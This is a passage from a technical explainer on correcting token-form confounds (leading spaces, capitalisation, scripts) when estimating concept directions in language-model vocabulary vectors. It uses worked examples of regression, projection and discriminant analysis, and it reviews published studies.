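= v·(γ("Queen") − γ("queen")) − v·(γ("King") − γ("king")).

Steering lowered the odds of "Queen" relative to "queen", so the first term in the second line is negative. It barely changed the odds of "King" relative to "king", so the second term is close to zero. The vector therefore separates "King" from "Queen" less than it separates "king" from "queen". This could be a real effect of case, but the lowercase pair may have been on the list used to compute the vector, which would increase the separation for that pair.

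Using another form of a word can also fix a mismatch in a list. The French "Ami" is capitalized like the German "Freund", so the difference between them doesn't reflect capitalization. The match is imperfect because "Ami" appears mostly at the start of a sentence or title, while "Freund" can appear anywhere in one.

### Regression on the mismatches

When matching would leave too few pairs, a regression can use the record to separate the concept from the mismatches. Let dᵢ be the difference vector of pair i and Δxᵢₖ its entry for property k. The model is

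dᵢ = c + Σₖ βₖ Δxᵢₖ + εᵢ.

Least squares finds the vectors c and βₖ that make the errors εᵢ as small as possible overall. The vector c is the estimated difference for a pair with no mismatch, so the researcher uses it as the concept direction.

The ten-pair example has one property, the leading space. The eight matched pairs have Δx = 0 and a difference of (1, 0). In the other two, only the first word has a space, so Δx = −1 and the difference is (1, −4). This gives

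c = (1, 0)
c − β = (1, −4), so β = (0, 4).

The regression recovers the concept exactly, and β is the effect of a space. But c is the average difference across the eight matched pairs, so dropping the mixed pairs would have given the same answer. Regression improves on dropping the mixed pairs only when the mismatches differ in direction or kind. For example, with four matched pairs, three that gain a space and three that lose one, c is the average of all ten differences, which is less noisy than the average of four.

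It fails completely when every pair has the same mismatch. If Δx = 1 throughout, the data determine only the sum

c + β = (1, 4).

The correct answer, c = (1, 0) and β = (0, 4), fits perfectly, but so does c = (1, 4) with β = 0. Some software reports an error here, while other software returns the solution with the smallest overall length, which splits the sum equally between c and β and gives c = (0.5, 2). This c points in the same wrong direction as the uncorrected mean, about 76 degrees from the concept.

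Short lists cause a similar problem. The "un-" list for LLaMA-2 has five pairs, so a regression with four form properties would have five unknown vectors and, at best, would fit the noise exactly.

The form effect can instead come from words outside the list. The vocabulary contains thousands of words with and without a leading space, so their average difference u has little noise. Subtracting δu from the mean difference then corrects even the list in which every pair is mismatched:

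(1, 4) − 1·(0, 4) = (1, 0).

Differences caused by spaces and capitals can be measured on a list of words and removed from words outside the list, provided that the effect is similar for both groups. This is much harder for differences between writing systems, because few words have a token in each of two scripts with the same meaning and language.

### Projecting out a form direction

Projection removes everything that lies along the form direction, without using the mismatch δ:

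γ′ = γ̃ − (⟨γ̃, u⟩ / ⟨u, u⟩) u.

Projecting out the space axis with the ordinary inner product turns both (1, −0.8) and (1, 4) into (1, 0). The choice of inner product matters when the concept and the form property are correlated across the vocabulary. Suppose the unembeddings have a variance of 1 along the concept axis and 5 along the space axis, with a covariance of 1 between the two. Projecting out the space axis with the causal inner product then turns (1, −0.8) into (1, 1).

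This looks like a mistake, since the matched pairs give (1, 0). But the steering vector is Cov(γ)⁻¹ times the direction, which gives the following results:

| Inner product used to project | Corrected direction | Steering vector | Steering vector · u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (1, 0) | (1.25, −0.25) | −1 |
| Causal | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 |

In this example, the vector corrected with the ordinary product recovers the average difference between matched words, but steering with it lowers the log-odds of spaced tokens over unspaced ones. Steering with the vector corrected with the causal product leaves those log-odds unchanged. The two corrected directions are 45 degrees apart, so a researcher should say which product they used.

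Projection has a longer history with older word vectors, which give each word a single vector regardless of context. In Spanish, "mujer" (woman) is feminine in both meaning and grammar, but "agua" (water) is feminine only in grammar. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, wanted a direction for gender in meaning, without grammatical gender. They computed a meaning direction from pairs such as "hombre" and "mujer", and a grammar direction from about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns. The cosine between the two directions was 0.389. They then used the ordinary inner product to project the grammar direction out of the meaning direction, which leaves √(1 − 0.389²), or 92%, of its original length and turns it by about 23 degrees.

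Some of what they removed was probably meaning, because their noun lists included words for people, such as "mujer". In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) reduced this problem by excluding people, occupations, family members and animals from the nouns that define the grammar direction. Similarly, when the concept is gender or language, the capital direction can be estimated from words unrelated to the concept, such as "always" and "Always".

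Careful word choice can't help if the concept itself involves the form property, as German does with its capitalized nouns. Write the mean French⇒German difference as

γ̃ = ℓ + (a + δ)u,

where ℓ is orthogonal to the capital direction u, δ comes from the word list, and a is a real connection between German and capitals in the model. Subtracting δu leaves ℓ + au. Projection leaves only ℓ, so it discards the connection along with the error. A detector of German based on ℓ would ignore a useful clue, the capital in the middle of a sentence. Projection also makes the overlap with capitals zero by construction, so the result can't be evidence that language and case are independent.

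*Double-Hard Debias* (2020) removes gender from older word vectors, on the premise that word frequency can distort the gender direction. It finds the directions in which the vectors vary most and tests each one separately by removing it, then removing gender, then clustering the words. It selects the direction whose removal makes the clusters reveal the least about the words' original gender bias. A similar procedure could help with feminine words that are rarer than their masculine partners, but the best-scoring direction might contain some gender as well as frequency.

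### Word sets that mix the forms

Park and colleagues (2025) estimated directions from sets of words instead of pairs. They took the sets from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns and verbs into categories, and included upper- and lowercase forms, plurals and verb tenses. A set for "mammal" can therefore contain " dog", " cats" and " Tiger". They required each set to have at least 50 words from the model's vocabulary.

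They first centred and whitened the unembeddings. For a category w, let μ be the mean of the resulting vectors and S their covariance within the set. The estimated direction is then proportional to

S⁻¹μ.

This is a form of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating groups. Multiplying by S⁻¹ gives less weight to a direction the more the words in the set differ along it. For example, if a set contains both " tiger" and " Tiger", the capitalisation direction gets less weight.

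A two-dimensional example shows when this works. Suppose a capital adds 2 units along the case axis and 20% of the vocabulary is capitalized. Words in the set have an average concept coordinate of 1, and everything apart from capitals contributes a variance of 0.25 along each axis. If half the set is capitalized, its mean is (1, 0.6), because its average case coordinate is 1 and that of the vocabulary is 0.4. The variance within the set is 0.25 along the concept axis and 1.25 along the case axis, so the discriminant direction is

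(1/0.25, 0.6/1.25) = (4, 0.48).

The table gives the angle between each estimate and the concept axis.

| Share of the set with a capital | Error of the mean | Error of the discriminant direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22° | 22° |
| Half | 31° | 7° |
| All | 58° | 58° |

Mixing the two letter cases makes the plain mean worse here but the discriminant direction much better. When all the words have the same case, even lowercase, the two methods give the same error. Park and colleagues used only tokens that start with a space, so their method likewise can't remove the space's effect from a single category's vector. Subtracting one category's vector from another's should remove most of it, since both sets of tokens start with a space.

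The penalty on case is also weaker in practice than in two dimensions. Gemma-2B's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, far more than the number of words in a typical set, so the researchers used a standard estimator that blends the measured covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix. The more weight the identity matrix gets, the closer the result is to the plain mean.

To test the directions, they estimated each one from 70% of a category's words and projected the remaining 30% onto it. They scaled the projections so that words in the category should score 1 and other words 0. In Gemma-2B, held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. Using the plain mean instead made the projections more variable for both training and held-out words. The discriminant method also worked for most categories in LLaMA-3-8B.

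As a control, the researchers randomly reassigned the unembeddings among the tokens and repeated the analysis. The held-out words scored close to 0. A direction fitted to a few dozen arbitrary vectors therefore doesn't predict other arbitrary vectors, and the original result must depend on something the words in a category share.

However, reassigning the vectors destroys information about form as well as meaning, so the control doesn't show which of the two the words share. A stricter control would exchange vectors only between tokens of the same form, such as spaced lowercase tokens. Any score above zero would then come from form. A random split can also make the test easier by putting " tiger" in the training set and " Tigers" in the test set. Keeping all forms of a word in the same set would prevent this.

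Gong and colleagues used a narrower control on their pairs of multi-token concepts that share a first token. They reassigned the vectors among the concepts to check whether success depends on each concept having its own vector.

### Published tests of the corrections

Most of these corrections follow from the additive model of token form and have little direct evidence from language models' vocabulary vectors.

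| Correction | Evidence from vocabulary vectors |
|---|---|
| Matching forms | Reif and colleagues used it, without comparing unmatched pairs |
| Comparing two forms of a list | Apparently none |
| Regression on mismatches | Apparently none |
| Projecting out a form direction | Apparently none, though tests exist for older word vectors and hidden states |
| Mixed word sets with discriminant analysis | Park and colleagues tested it on held-out words, but not its effect on case |

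In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) compared concept directions before and after whitening, which shrinks form differences without specifically targeting them. They computed directions for 28 scales, such as kind–cruel, using ten pairs of single-token opposites for each. They then projected the input embeddings of 301 words onto these directions and compared the projections with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. In Gemma 3 models, the correlations ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across the scales. Whitening reduced the average correlation by about 20%.

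The researchers argue that whitening removes real connections between concepts. People who rate something as soft also tend to rate it as kind, and the unwhitened vectors reflect this. Another possibility is that whitening amplifies noise in directions where the embeddings vary little, which could matter with only ten pairs per scale. Either way, the result is a reason to prefer a correction that targets a known form difference over one that reshapes the whole space.

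Kozlowski and colleagues also scaled each pair's difference to length one before averaging, which limits the influence of unusually long differences. In the ten-pair example, this shortens the two mixed differences from (1, −4) to about (0.24, −0.97) and reduces the error from 39 degrees to 13, without anyone having to identify the mixed pairs. Scaling does not reduce the error when all the pairs share the mismatch.

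Removing differences in form can also weaken the concept being measured. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) found that reducing words to their dictionary forms before training may weaken both grammatical gender and gender stereotypes in the vectors. Tests of a correction should therefore measure both how much of the form difference it removes and how much of the concept it preserves.

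Xiao and Li applied such a pair of scores to hidden states from four Spanish, French and multilingual models. They estimated the grammar direction from about 6,000 nouns per language, placed in neutral template sentences or taken from Wikipedia. After projecting out this direction, they measured how much grammatical gender remained in the nouns and how well the model still distinguished 100 pairs of occupations, such as "actor" and "actriz". Template sentences worked best, and a simple difference of means beat discriminant analysis and another trained classifier.

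Park and colleagues preferred discriminant analysis, but for a different task. They worked with WordNet categories, which may have only 50 words, and wanted the words within each category to have similar projections. With thousands of nouns in two balanced groups, most of the noise in a mean averages out, while a classifier may rely on any incidental difference between the groups. The plain mean is therefore a reasonable default for a concept with many well-matched pairs.

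For token form, the first score could be the share of the direction's dot product with u that a correction removes. The second could be the share of the projection of held-out, matched pairs that the correction keeps. The harmonic mean of the two is low if either is low. A correction that removes 90% of the space effect but keeps only 40% of the concept would score 0.55, while one that removes 70% and keeps 95% would score 0.81.
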